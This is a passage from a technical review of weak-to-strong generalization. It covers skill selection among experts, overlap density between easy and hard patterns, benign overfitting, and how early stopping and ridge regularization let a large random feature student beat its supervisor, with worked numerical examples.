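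Voting fails when non-experts share a misconception, and Abreu and colleagues think this is common in practice. Skill selection can still work if experts write more about the topics they know. For two experts, *a* and *b*, the paper derives a condition that must hold for the model to beat both:

average of (reward of *a* − reward of *b*) × (share of text from *a* − share of text from *b*) > 0

The average is over the test questions. The product is positive on a question when the better expert also wrote more of the relevant text. Suppose a doctor is right about medicine 90% of the time and about law 50% of the time, while a lawyer has the reverse record. If half the questions are about medicine and half are about law, both experts score 70%. A model trained on equal amounts of text from both experts in each field also scores 70% at temperature 1. If the doctor instead writes 90% of the medical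 text and the lawyer 90% of the legal text, the model scores 86% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%) without lowering the temperature.

In the synthetic test, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas, and each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect at both levels, and it rose as experts kept more closely to their own areas. If the simulated experts made their errors independently, as they did in the denoising test, some of this accuracy may also come from voting.

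Skill generalization applies to questions that no expert covered. The test used questions that join two facts, such as which award a film's screenwriter received, where one expert knew the screenwriter and another knew the award. The experts wrote only correct facts here, so the test concerns incomplete supervision more than faulty supervision. The training data also included up to 80,000 joined facts for which a single expert knew both parts, to teach the model how to answer such questions.

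A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model answered 34% of the new questions that joined separate facts. Guessing the most common answer of the right kind would score 20%. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the step turns the problem back into skill selection, because each separate fact is known to some expert.

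The paper explains why a model might learn to join facts by assuming a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its data. Memorizing joined facts takes one entry per example, while combining single facts takes one entry per single fact plus a fixed amount of complexity for the combining step. Combining is simpler once the joined examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset that added complexity. The largest training set had 80,000 joined examples and about 54,500 single facts, so unless the added complexity is large, the ideal learner should have combined the facts reliably. A score of 34% suggests that real models have only a loose tendency to learn the simplest rule.

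Even the limited success may be partly due to pretraining. The facts were new, but Llama 3.2's pretraining data probably included many questions that require combining two facts, so the test doesn't show that a model can learn to combine facts from the experts' text alone.

Abreu and colleagues also state that their framework does not cover "skill discovery". They do not define the term, but it presumably means acquiring an ability that none of the experts has and that combining their knowledge would not produce. This is the most interesting case for superhuman AI, and their experiments do not test it.

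### One supervisor instead of many

Most of the gains in both transcendence papers come from groups of experts. A weak-to-strong experiment usually has one supervisor, whose answer to a given question may not vary at all. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, the supervisor labelled puzzles at temperature 0, so it always gave its most probable move. This removed random variation from the labels before the student saw them, and the remaining mistakes were ones the supervisor would repeat on the same puzzle.

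A small simulation by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the difference. Five experts sorted random 100-number inputs into ten classes, each consistently applying its own slightly distorted version of the true rule. A simple linear model trained on 10,000 examples, each labelled by a random expert, beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. If trained on labels from just one of these experts, the same model could represent that expert's distorted rule and would learn it with enough data.

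Adding more supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes. The majority vote of a hundred supervisors is almost never wrong if each is independently wrong 30% of the time, but it is no better than one supervisor's answer if they are all wrong on the same 30% of questions. Human raters who judge work beyond their understanding could easily be wrong on the same questions, since they may all find the same mistakes convincing.

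A student can still average away some of a single supervisor's errors, because part of what the supervisor learned reflects chance features of its training data. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses this for linear regression, in which models predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The student can filter out much of the supervisor's chance error, but its performance is limited by what the supervisor is structurally unable to learn. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, reach a more optimistic result for models that use fixed random features. Their student can improve on its supervisor whether chance error or bias (systematic error) dominates. Neither result concerns large networks that learn their own features.

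Large pretrained students have another advantage when they learn from a single supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often, and suggested that pretrained models have difficulty fitting smaller models' errors when finetuning data is limited. A student trained from scratch has only the weak labels to learn from. It can avoid copying a single supervisor's consistent mistakes only if the correct answers are easier to learn than the mistakes, for instance because the inputs contain a second pattern that the supervisor cannot detect.

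## How can a student learn a pattern its supervisor cannot detect?

A student can learn a pattern that its supervisor cannot detect if the pattern often appears together with one the supervisor recognises. The supervisor labels those inputs correctly using the pattern it knows. The student trains on these inputs and labels, so it can learn which label the other pattern indicates and use that pattern where it appears alone. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization through the Data-Centric Lens*, call the share of inputs that contain both patterns the overlap density, and argue that it largely determines how far a student can surpass its supervisor.

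In film reviews, the easy pattern might be opinion words such as "dreadful" or "wonderful", and the hard pattern might be remarks that only imply a verdict, such as that the reviewer checked their watch every ten minutes. A supervisor that detects only opinion words can correctly label a review that calls the film dreadful and also mentions the watch. From many such reviews, a student can learn that watch-checking indicates a negative review. It can then classify reviews without opinion words, on which the supervisor can only guess.

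### Counting the labels

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 reviews. The easy pattern appears alone in 400, both patterns appear in 300, and the hard pattern appears alone in the other 300. The supervisor correctly labels all 700 reviews that contain the easy pattern and half of the other 300, so it gets 850 right, or 85%.

The hard pattern appears in 600 reviews. The label agrees with it in all 300 overlapping reviews and in 150 of the 300 hard-only ones, or 75% overall. A student that learns one rule for the hard pattern will therefore learn the right rule. If it applies that rule to the hard-only reviews, its accuracy rises to 100%.

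The student could not have learned this rule from the hard-only reviews, because half of their labels are wrong. Random errors average out only when most labels on similar inputs are correct, and here the correct majority comes from a different group of reviews. The student must therefore treat the hard pattern the same way whether or not the review also contains opinion words.

Now suppose only 100 reviews overlap and the supervisor is wrong on 80% of the hard-only reviews. The labels agree with the hard pattern in 100 + 60 = 160 of 400 reviews, so the student learns the reverse of the correct rule and treats watch-checking as praise. If it still follows opinion words wherever they appear, it gets 500 of the 800 reviews right (62.5%), while the supervisor gets 560 right (70%).

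A supervisor that simply cannot see the hard pattern should be wrong about half the time on a balanced yes/no task. An error rate of 80% means that something else misleads it, such as the polite tone of many implied criticisms. If the supervisor labels all overlapping inputs correctly and gets a fraction *e* of the hard-only inputs wrong, the labels favour the correct rule when

number of overlapping inputs > (2*e* − 1) × number of hard-only inputs

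With *e* = 0.5, the right-hand side is zero, so any overlap helps if there is enough data. With *e* = 0.8 and 300 hard-only reviews, the dataset needs more than 180 overlapping reviews.

### From overlapping inputs to hard ones

Shin and colleagues prove a bound on the student's error on hard-only inputs. They adapt a framework from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), which depends on neighbouring inputs, for example two texts that paraphrase each other. Their main assumption, called expansion, is that the correctly labelled overlapping inputs have enough neighbours among the hard-only inputs that the supervisor got wrong. A student that is right about the overlapping inputs and consistent between neighbours must then correct many of the supervisor's mistakes:

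share of mistakes corrected ≥ *c* × share of overlapping inputs handled well

Here *c* measures the strength of the expansion, and "handled well" means that the student is right about the input and consistent with its neighbours. If *c* is 0.6 and the student handles 90% of the correctly labelled overlapping inputs well, it corrects at least 54% of the supervisor's mistakes on hard-only inputs. The student is then more accurate than the supervisor on those inputs, as long as it rejects fewer correct labels than it corrects mistakes.

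The proof assumes that the supervisor is wrong on at most half of the hard-only inputs, so it does not cover the example with an 80% error rate. It also applies only to students that already meet its conditions and does not show that training will produce such a student.

### Looking for overlap in real data

Real datasets are not labelled with the patterns each input contains, so Shin and colleagues estimate this from the supervisor's confidence and the similarity between inputs. They classify the inputs on which the supervisor is least confident as hard-only, because a supervisor that detects no useful pattern should have low confidence. They then compare each remaining input with the hard-only group using the last-layer features of a neural network. An input that closely resembles at least one hard-only input counts as overlapping, and the others count as easy-only. They set the confidence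 and similarity cut-offs with a statistical method that looks for abrupt changes in the sorted scores.

These estimates are rough. A supervisor can be confidently wrong, and it can be unsure about a question that is ambiguous but contains no hidden pattern. Shin and colleagues also chose their similarity measure after trying several alternatives.

They ran their language experiments on 19 datasets with the same pair of models as EleutherAI, using Llama 3 8B as the student. They trained linear probes instead of finetuning the whole models. The estimated overlap ranged from 13% of inputs in PAWS, which asks whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, to 77% in a collection of Amazon product reviews. For each dataset, they built training sets of the same size and varied the share of overlapping inputs from 0% to 100%.

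Student accuracy generally rose with the share of overlapping inputs. When overlap was low or detection was poor, students could do worse than their supervisors. With moderate overlap, they did about as well as their supervisors or slightly better, and with high overlap they approached the strong ceiling.

However, label accuracy could also explain the trend. The non-overlapping group includes all the inputs on which the supervisor was least confident, so replacing non-overlapping inputs with overlapping ones probably makes the labels more accurate too. In HellaSwag, the method had classified about 86% of the non-overlapping inputs as hard-only.

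More accurate labels can help a great deal, even without a search for overlap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a filter that selects labels only for their likely correctness, which tends to favour easier inputs. On the five multiple-choice benchmarks, it raised OLMo2-13B's average accuracy from 74.7% to 80.9%, nearly as high as with correct labels. They trained the filter on correctly labelled questions from another benchmark. Selecting the labels on which the supervisor was most confident raised accuracy only to 75.1%.

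To separate the two explanations, Shin and colleagues used synthetic data to compare overlapping inputs with easy-only inputs whose labels were just as accurate. Each input had 20 numbers for the easy pattern and 20 for the hard one, and the supervisor received zeros in place of the hard numbers. The supervisor and student were both logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers.

Training on more overlapping inputs raised the student's accuracy mainly on hard-only inputs, where the supervisor was guessing. Adding easy-only inputs did not produce this improvement. Adding hard-only inputs did not help either, because too many of their labels were wrong. This student had no pretraining, so it must have learned the hard pattern from the weak labels.

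In the synthetic tests, the student needed much more data when detection errors put hard-only inputs in the overlapping set. Easy-only inputs did little harm until they made up about 30% of the set, when the student began to rely too heavily on the easy pattern.

Shin and colleagues found further evidence in nine datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark in which several rough sources label each input. The supervisor was a statistical model that combined these labels, and the student was a small four-layer network. On many of the datasets, the student overtook its supervisor as the share of overlapping inputs grew. The trend also appeared, though less clearly, when they replaced the network with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and gave it the raw inputs. The effect therefore does not seem to require a pretrained student or even a neural network, although these experiments have the same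 problem with label accuracy as the language experiments.

Estimates of overlap can also guide data collection. Shin and colleagues split datasets into two sources, one with 90% overlap and one with 10%. They then used an algorithm that gradually favours the source with more overlap while continuing to sample the other. On the product reviews and on DREAM, a test of dialogue comprehension, students trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on data drawn at random. They do not expect this method to work on datasets where overlap is rare or hard to detect.

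### A network that starts from random weights

The expansion bound leaves open whether ordinary training finds the hard pattern. *From Linear to Nonlinear* addresses this question by following each training step of a student with random initial weights.

Each input has three patches, like pieces of an image. Two contain signals that depend on the correct answer, yes or no, and the third contains random noise. Each answer has an easy signal, which always looks the same, and a hard signal, which appears equally often as *v* and its opposite, −*v*. In a photograph, the hard signal could be a mark that indicates the same answer whether it is lighter or darker than its background.

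The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which multiplies every patch by the same list of weights and adds up the results. If its weights give *v* a score of 2, they must give −*v* a score of −2. So whatever the weights are, the hard signal counts towards the correct answer as often as against it. The paper proves that every supervisor of this type is wrong on exactly half of all hard-only inputs, so more training data cannot improve its accuracy on them.

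The student also examines each patch separately, but it has many lists of weights, called filters. It passes each filter's score through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One filter can then detect *v* while another detects −*v*:

score for *v*: ReLU(2) + ReLU(−2) = 2 + 0 = 2

score for −*v*: ReLU(−2) + ReLU(2) = 0 + 2 = 2

Two filters for each answer are enough to build a network that makes no errors on this task.

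The student's filters start out random and very small, but by chance some lean slightly towards *v* and others towards −*v*. If most inputs with the hard signal have correct labels, training pushes each filter further in the direction it already leans. The student ends up with filters that detect both versions of a signal its supervisor could not use.

As in the counting example, the correct majority comes from overlapping inputs. The theorems require these to outnumber the hard-only inputs by a large enough factor, which the paper does not specify. Its simulation suggests this requirement is stricter than necessary. The simulated data was 40% easy-only, 30% overlapping and 30% hard-only, the same mix as in the 1,000 reviews. After training on 5,000 correct labels, the supervisor reached 85.1% accuracy, almost exactly what counting predicts.

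### Few labels and many labels

With few examples, the student can memorize the noise in each one and fit every weak label, right or wrong. This is overfitting, but it does not always hurt accuracy on new inputs, because the memorized noise does not appear in them. If the student has also learned the signals, it can still classify new inputs correctly. Researchers call this benign overfitting. In this model, the outcome depends on the ratio

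*n* × *p*² × *s*⁴ / (*σ*⁴ × *d*)

where *n* is the number of weak labels, *p* the share of overlapping inputs, *s* the strength of the hard signal, *σ* the strength of the noise and *d* the number of values in each patch. Above a certain constant, the student's error is far below its supervisor's. Below another constant, overfitting is harmful, and the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. If the overlap falls by half, the student needs four times as many labels to keep the ratio the same. If the hard signal is half as strong, it needs sixteen times as many.

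In the simulation, the ratio is about 0.5 for 75 weak labels and 13.5 for 2,000. The student trained on 75 labels fit all of them but was only about as accurate as its supervisor on new inputs. The student trained on 2,000 labels surpassed its supervisor.

With 20,000 labels, the student learned the signals before it memorized much noise. Early in training, it classified new inputs almost perfectly, but its answers matched the weak labels only about as often as those labels were correct, because it was rejecting the wrong ones. The paper proves that, with enough data, the student at some point in training gives the correct answer for every training input, including the mislabelled ones. In the experiments, accuracy on new inputs often fell after that point to the supervisor's level or below.

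The counting example helps explain this decline. With the standard loss, each label influences a training step in proportion to the probability the student assigns to the opposite answer. This probability starts at about 0.5 for every label, so the 450 labels that agree with the hard pattern initially outweigh the 150 that contradict it.

Suppose the student later becomes 99% sure of the correct answer on the 300 overlapping reviews and 90% sure on the 300 hard-only ones. The overlapping labels then have a combined weight of 300 × 0.01 = 3. The 150 correct hard-only labels have a combined weight of 150 × 0.1 = 15, and the 150 wrong ones 150 × 0.9 = 135, so training now pushes the student away from the rule it has learned. *From Linear to Nonlinear* gives this kind of imbalance as the likely cause of the decline but does not prove it.

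The supervisor's guesses on hard-only inputs are also not fully random, because they depend mostly on the noise patch, and in a fixed way. Since ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*, the student's filters can exactly reproduce any linear score, including the supervisor's. With enough data and training, the student could learn to copy the guesses. Early stopping avoids this, but the theorem does not give a practical way to choose when to stop without correct labels. Burns and colleagues also needed such labels for this on their language tasks.

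The paper also tests the idea on handwritten digits. The researchers reduced the brightness of digits 4 through 9 to 2% of the original, surrounded every digit with noise, and placed two digits side by side, either both even or both odd. The models had to classify each pair as even or odd. If all digits are equally common, about 16% of the pairs have two bright digits, 48% have one bright and one dim, and 36% have two dim. The supervisor was a small network trained on 500 correct labels, and the student was a larger convolutional network.

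| Weak labels | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The gain appeared and then shrank as the number of labels grew, as the theory suggests. But the student's accuracy varied across the five runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points, and only the gain at 1,000 labels was clearly larger than chance would produce. The supervisor in this test was also nonlinear, so it might have learned to recognize the dim digits with more training data.

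### How much of this is new learning?

In the simulation from *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the student learned to detect the hard signal, even though neither its initial random weights nor its supervisor contained a useful detector for it. The student did more than average away errors, because it learned a rule that its supervisor could not have represented.

The student's architecture had to be capable of expressing that rule. A second linear network would have failed on hard-only inputs, as the supervisor did. The student's filters suit a signal that appears in one patch and has two opposite versions, and the researchers designed the task around this difference. A network can therefore have a large built-in advantage on a particular task even without pretraining.

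The Llama 3 results are weaker evidence of new learning because the students were linear probes on frozen features. Overlapping inputs may have helped the probes find the right features, but training the probes could not add new ones.

A pretrained student can also do well on hard inputs without learning anything from overlap. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a task whose answer has an easy component, specific to the task, and a hard component that many tasks share. The supervisor can teach only the easy component. The student learns that component from the weak labels and keeps what it learned about the hard one in pretraining.

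Removing the overlapping inputs could help tell these cases apart. If the student learned the hard pattern from overlap, its advantage on hard-only inputs should disappear, whereas an advantage from pretraining could remain. Shin and colleagues trained students on sets with no detected overlap, but those sets probably also had less accurate labels. A cleaner test would keep label accuracy the same and measure performance on hard-only inputs separately.

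Learning through overlap also requires data in which the hard pattern occurs alongside something the supervisor can judge. Without such examples, if the supervisor's guesses are unrelated to the pattern, the weak labels carry no information about what it means. For a superhuman system, the useful examples would be those where people can confirm an answer by a simple sign, even though they cannot follow the harder reasoning that leads to it. Such examples may be scarce for the skills that people understand least.

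Learning the pattern also depends on the student's random initialization. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, two filters per answer can express the rule, but the theorems require a number that grows slowly with the size of the training set, and the simulation used 50. With more filters, some are more likely to partly align with each version of the hard signal at initialization, and training can then strengthen them. Training cannot change the filters in a random feature network, so the useful features must be present at initialization, which makes the size of the network much more important.

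## Can a larger network do the work of pretraining?

A larger network can partly replace pretraining, but only on tasks that its architecture already makes easy to learn. In the simplest models that researchers have analysed, a large untrained student can remove most of a small supervisor's error, even though the two differ only in size. This gain has a strict upper limit and disappears when the correct answer is no easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's mistakes.

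### Networks with fixed random features

These results concern random feature networks, which have two layers. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a simple function such as ReLU. The weights in these sums are random and never change. Training adjusts only the second layer, which sets how much each unit contributes to the output:

prediction = (*w*₁ × unit₁ + *w*₂ × unit₂ + … + *w*ₘ × unitₘ) / √*m*

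Here *m* is the number of units and the *w*'s are the trained weights. A larger network simply has more of these fixed features.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) use one such network to supervise another with many more units. Neither network is pretrained. The supervisor trains on unlimited correct answers, so it is limited only by its small size. The student's output weights start at zero, so it initially predicts zero for every input, and it trains only on the supervisor's predictions.

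The task is to predict a number, and the error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. PGR here uses these errors in place of accuracies.

### How early stopping removes the supervisor's mistakes

The supervisor has to build the target, the function that gives the correct answers, from a small number of random features. Each feature contains a little of the target mixed with many unrelated patterns, and a small network cannot cancel all of these patterns. Its predictions are therefore a slightly weakened copy of the target plus small errors spread over a very large number of other patterns. Mathematically, each pattern is a direction in a space of functions.

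Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.1 and the target lies along a single direction. A supervisor with the best fit its features allow then reproduces the target at 0.9 of its full strength. The missing 0.1 contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the mistakes in other directions contribute the remaining 0.09. A student that learned the weakened copy and ignored everything else would have an error of 0.01. If the ceiling error is zero,

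PGR = (0.1 − 0.01) / (0.1 − 0) = 0.9

Early stopping comes close to this. A very wide student learns a direction faster when its features represent that direction more strongly. After training for a time *t*, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−strength × *t*) of the component of the supervisor's predictions along that direction. The table shows the case where the target's direction has a strength of 1 and the supervisor's other errors lie in directions with a strength of 0.001.

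| Training time | Share of the target's direction learned | Share of the other directions learned | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.19 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.010 |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.046 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99% | 0.099 |

At time 7, the student has learned almost all of the weakened target and almost none of the mistakes. If training continues, the student eventually copies the mistakes too, and its error returns to 0.1.

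The student gets no signal about which parts of the labels are wrong. It first learns the parts that lie in strong directions, whether they are right or wrong, and early stopping ends training before it learns the rest. The method works only because the target lies in a strong direction and most of the supervisor's error lies in weak ones.

The student's size matters because a small student, like the supervisor, would have chance irregularities in its features. With many units, these average out. How many units are enough is an open question. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse an infinitely wide student in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. They leave the finite case to future work but expect the results to hold once the student is large enough to learn the target.

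### Limits on the gain

Medvedev and colleagues prove that, with a suitable stopping time, the student's error falls faster than the supervisor's as the supervisor improves. For ReLU networks, the student's error is at most of the order of

(supervisor error)^1.49

and for linear networks, which leave out the ReLU step, the exponent is 2. The ReLU result depends on an unproven assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian (bell-curve) variables. Both results ignore constant factors. If those factors were 1, a supervisor error of 0.1 would give a student error of about 0.032 and a PGR of 0.68 with the first exponent, or 0.01 and 0.9 with the second.

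The same work also sets a lower limit on the student's error. Training from zero can give the student anywhere from none to all of what the supervisor's predictions contain in each direction, but never more than all of it. If the supervisor reproduces the target at 0.9 of its strength, the student has no way to learn that it should scale this up to 1. For a supervisor with error *L*, the limit is

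student error ≥ ¼ × (√(1 + 3*L*) − √(1 − *L*))²

When *L* is small, the right-hand side is close to *L*². A supervisor error of 0.1 gives a minimum student error of about 0.009, so the hypothetical student with an error of 0.01 is near the limit. The limit is much more restrictive for poor supervisors. With a supervisor error of 0.5, the student's error is at least 0.19, and with 0.9 it is at least 0.65. If the ceiling error is zero, the highest possible PGR is 0.91 for a supervisor error of 0.1, 0.62 for 0.5 and 0.28 for 0.9.

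Medvedev and colleagues prove that a strong student cannot become accurate by learning from a supervisor that is barely better than chance. The result holds for any supervisor and student features and for a broad class of learning rules, including cases where the student's features came from pretraining. In these models, pretraining can therefore help a student approach this limit on accuracy but not exceed it. The proof assumes fixed features, so it does not directly cover a student that develops new ones from the weak labels.

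A limit on squared error is also not a limit on wrong answers, because a student can do much better on a yes/no task than its squared error suggests. Suppose the correct answer is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and a student predicts 0.4 for every yes and −0.4 for every no. Its squared error is 0.36, but every prediction has the correct sign.

### When to stop training

Oliveira and Paquette work out more precisely how the gain depends on the stopping time. In their main model, each input is a list of *d* numbers with a fixed norm, and targets are sorted by degree. A degree-one target is a weighted sum of these numbers, a degree-two target involves products of two of them, and a degree-four target involves products of four. Each additional degree multiplies both the number of independent patterns and the time the network needs to learn any one of them by a factor of about *d*.

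A supervisor with *d* inputs and *d*ᵃ units can learn a target of degree *k* only if *a* is greater than *k*. Its error is on the order of *d*^−(*a* − *k*), and a student that stops training at the right time has an error on the order of the square of the supervisor's. With 100 inputs, a degree-two target and a supervisor with 100³ (one million) units, the errors would be on the order of 1/100 for the supervisor and 1/10,000 for the student. This raises the exponent relating the student's error to the supervisor's from 1.49 to 2 for ReLU networks, at least for targets of a single degree.

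The result applies to formulas that approximate the two networks' errors. Oliveira and Paquette have not proved that these formulas are accurate for ReLU networks, but their simulations with 8, 16 and 28 inputs matched them closely. The formulas also imply that the student's error cannot fall below the square of the supervisor's for any stopping time, target or type of unit, so an exponent of 2 is the best possible.

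The stopping time does not have to be exact. Suppose the target has degree two and the supervisor has *d*⁵ units, so its error is of order *d*⁻³. A student that stops once it has learned the degree-two patterns has an error of order *d*⁻⁶. If it trains about *d*² times longer and also learns the degree-four patterns, its error is of order *d*⁻⁵, which is still far below the supervisor's. It loses this advantage only if it goes on to learn the degree-six patterns, which include the supervisor's main mistakes. Stopping before it has learned the degree-two patterns is worse than any of these, because the student then misses most of the target.

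This wide window would help in practice, because finding the best moment to stop training a language model required correct labels. But someone still has to know roughly how complex the target is, which may be unclear for a task that nobody can do well.

Targets that mix several degrees are more difficult. Oliveira and Paquette consider one that is almost entirely of degree two but has a small degree-four part, which accounts for about 1/*d* of the total. A supervisor with *d*³ units learns the degree-two part and misses the degree-four part. With 100 inputs, its error is of the order of 1/100, about the same as in the single-degree example with a million units. The student in that example could reduce the error to the order of 1/10,000, but with the mixed target no stopping time improves on the supervisor by more than a constant factor. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the degree-four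 part, which the student cannot recover because the supervisor could not represent it.

The supervisor's error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much a student can gain. Two supervisors with the same size and similar error rates can lead to opposite results, depending on whether their errors are scattered irregularities or a missing part of the answer.

The student may not achieve the full gain even if the supervisor can learn every part of the target. If the supervisor has *d*⁵ units and the degree-four part is of order *d*⁻⁵, the student must train long enough to learn that small part. During that time, it also copies degree-four mistakes that the supervisor made on the main part. The best possible student error is then the supervisor's error to the power of 5/3, instead of its square.

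### Students with better regularization

Early stopping and the ridge penalty are both forms of regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its labels too closely. The ridge penalty does this by penalizing large weights during training, which pulls the model's predictions towards zero. With either method, a student can improve on its supervisor by being regularized more strongly, even if it is no larger.

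Moniri and Hassani show this for ordinary linear models. Their supervisor learns from correct answers with random noise added, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on new inputs. Both use a ridge penalty. The best penalty for the supervisor is

noise variance × number of inputs / number of training examples

With 500 inputs, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 0.25. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, the student cannot beat the supervisor, because the supervisor has already shrunk its predictions enough or too much and the student can only shrink them further.

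If the supervisor's penalty is too low, the student can correct for this. In the same example, if the target's weights have a total squared size of 1, Moniri and Hassani's formulas give a supervisor with no penalty an error of about 0.33 beyond the unavoidable noise. A student with a well-chosen penalty and unlimited weak labels would reduce this to 0.25. But a supervisor with the best penalty would have had an error of about 0.24, so tuning the supervisor would have worked slightly better than training a student.

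A student with fewer weak labels than inputs can beat its supervisor only under stricter conditions. It cannot recover everything the supervisor learned, so its penalty must fall within a particular range, and for some combinations of noise, data and supervisor penalty, no student penalty works.

Wu and colleagues extend the analysis to random feature networks with ridge penalties and study how quickly errors fall as the supervisor gets more training data. If the error is proportional to *n*^−*b*, where *n* is the number of examples, a higher scaling exponent *b* means faster improvement. They find that a student cannot have a higher exponent than a supervisor whose size and penalty are optimal. If the supervisor is poorly tuned, the student's exponent is sometimes higher, and it may even reach the best possible value when more data does not reduce the supervisor's error at all.

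In one case that their formulas cover, the best exponent is 2/3. A supervisor with more features than training examples and almost no penalty fits the noise in its data, so its exponent is zero and more data does not reduce its error. The student can still reach 2/3 if it has at least as many weak labels as the supervisor had examples, a suitable penalty and on the order of *n*^(1/3) features. For a million examples, that is around 100 features, while the supervisor has more than a million. The student's error would then be on the order of 1/10,000.

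The "strong" student in this example is a much smaller network than its supervisor. Wu and colleagues find that a student can improve the scaling law only if the supervisor fits finer detail than the student does. Their result holds only when both the ridge penalty and the size of the networks can vary. They contrast it with earlier work on linear regression without a ridge penalty, where training on another model's labels reduced the error but left the scaling exponent unchanged.

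These results complicate the idea that size can replace pretraining. Medvedev and colleagues give the supervisor unlimited correct data, so its small size is the only limitation a student can improve on. With limited, noisy data, a supervisor can fail because it is too flexible, and its student then needs to be less flexible. In both cases, the student gains by removing errors the supervisor could have avoided, with more units in the first case and a higher penalty in the second.

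### Averaging over possible supervisors

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, offer a more general account in which the student's size does matter. If a supervisor trained many times on different samples of data, each run would produce slightly different predictions. A given student could have come from any of several of these supervisors, and the average of their predictions contains less chance error than any single one. For squared error, averaged over runs, they prove that

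student error ≤ supervisor error − disagreement + remainder

The disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions. The remainder is zero if the student's predictions match the average over the supervisors that could have produced it, and all of the disagreement is then improvement over the supervisor. Unlike earlier proofs of this kind, this one does not assume realizability, meaning that the student can represent the correct answer exactly.

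A larger student comes closer to this average in an example that Xu and colleagues work out. The supervisor is a linear model whose weights vary randomly from run to run, and the student is a much larger network with a fixed random first layer and a ridge penalty. If there are fewer weak labels than inputs, the remainder vanishes as the student grows, and the gain approaches

variance of the supervisor's weights × (1 − number of weak labels / number of inputs)

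A student with 1,000 inputs and 600 weak labels avoids about 40% of the supervisor's chance error, because 600 labels are too few to determine 1,000 weights. With nearly as many labels as inputs, this gain would almost disappear.

In this example, making the student larger guarantees a gain, but Xu and colleagues note that the gain settles at its minimum as the student grows. The example also has little to do with learning a task. Its assumptions fix the size of the part that all the supervisors share, while the random part grows with the number of inputs. As the inputs increase, the labels therefore become almost entirely noise, and the student benefits by copying only some of that noise.

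In experiments with GPT-2 and Qwen models on product reviews, Xu and colleagues found that students had a lower test loss when they learned from the combined predictions of several supervisors, each trained on a separate part of the data. As the theory suggests, larger students with a single supervisor came closer to the results of students with several. But these models were pretrained, so the larger students had probably also learned more about language beforehand, and the experiments cannot separate that advantage from the effect of size.

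For classification, the theory favours students that make confident predictions, which is consistent with the benefit of Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. Xu and colleagues also tested a version of the standard loss that swaps the roles of the student's and supervisor's probabilities. With the swapped loss, accuracy stayed high even when they moved all the supervisor's probabilities very close to 50%, whereas with the standard loss it dropped rapidly. The altered probabilities still favoured the same answers, so this shows that a student can learn from a very unsure supervisor, but the supervisor must still give the right answer the higher probability.

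### What the architecture already favours

Before training, the random feature student predicts zero for every input, so it has no information about its task. However, its features represent some directions much more strongly than others, which gives it a built-in bias toward some answers. The proof by Medvedev and colleagues requires the target to lie in the strongly represented directions.

The example with a supervisor error of 0.1 shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the student's features represent every direction equally strongly. The student then learns the target and the supervisor's mistakes at the same rate. If it has learned a share *s* of both, its error is

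(1 − 0.9*s*)² + 0.09*s*² = 1 − 1.8*s* + 0.9*s*²

This falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0.1 when *s* reaches 1. The student never beats its supervisor, regardless of its width or when training stops. If the target is in a weak direction and the mistakes are in strong ones, early stopping keeps the mistakes and discards most of the target.

Some networks cannot fit certain targets even partly, however many units they have. ReLU(*x*) equals *x*/2 + |*x*|/2, which is a linear term plus a term that is the same for *x* and −*x*. Any sum of such units is therefore a linear function plus one that does not change when all the inputs change sign. A target such as *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ changes sign with its inputs but is not linear. In Oliveira and Paquette's setting, it has no overlap with anything the network can produce, so the best prediction is zero everywhere and the error stays at 1, even with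 more units, more training or correct labels.

Changing the type of unit changes which targets a network can represent. Units based on tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, can represent *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ but not a product of two inputs. Adding a typical constant offset to each unit's input lets them represent targets of every degree. The choice of architecture therefore determines which tasks a student can learn, and part of that choice may be accidental. Even when the network can represent every degree, it is strongly biased towards low ones. With 100 inputs, a supervisor needs more than 100 million units to learn a degree-four target well, and a smaller supervisor's student has little to improve on.

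Moniri and Hassani's equations make the comparison with pretraining explicit. In a second version of their linear model, the student's ridge penalty is much lighter along one particular direction, so the student learns that direction more readily. Its overlap with the target, *ζ*, runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The difference between the student's and the supervisor's errors becomes

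(difference with an ordinary penalty) − *ζ*² × (benefit of a perfect match)

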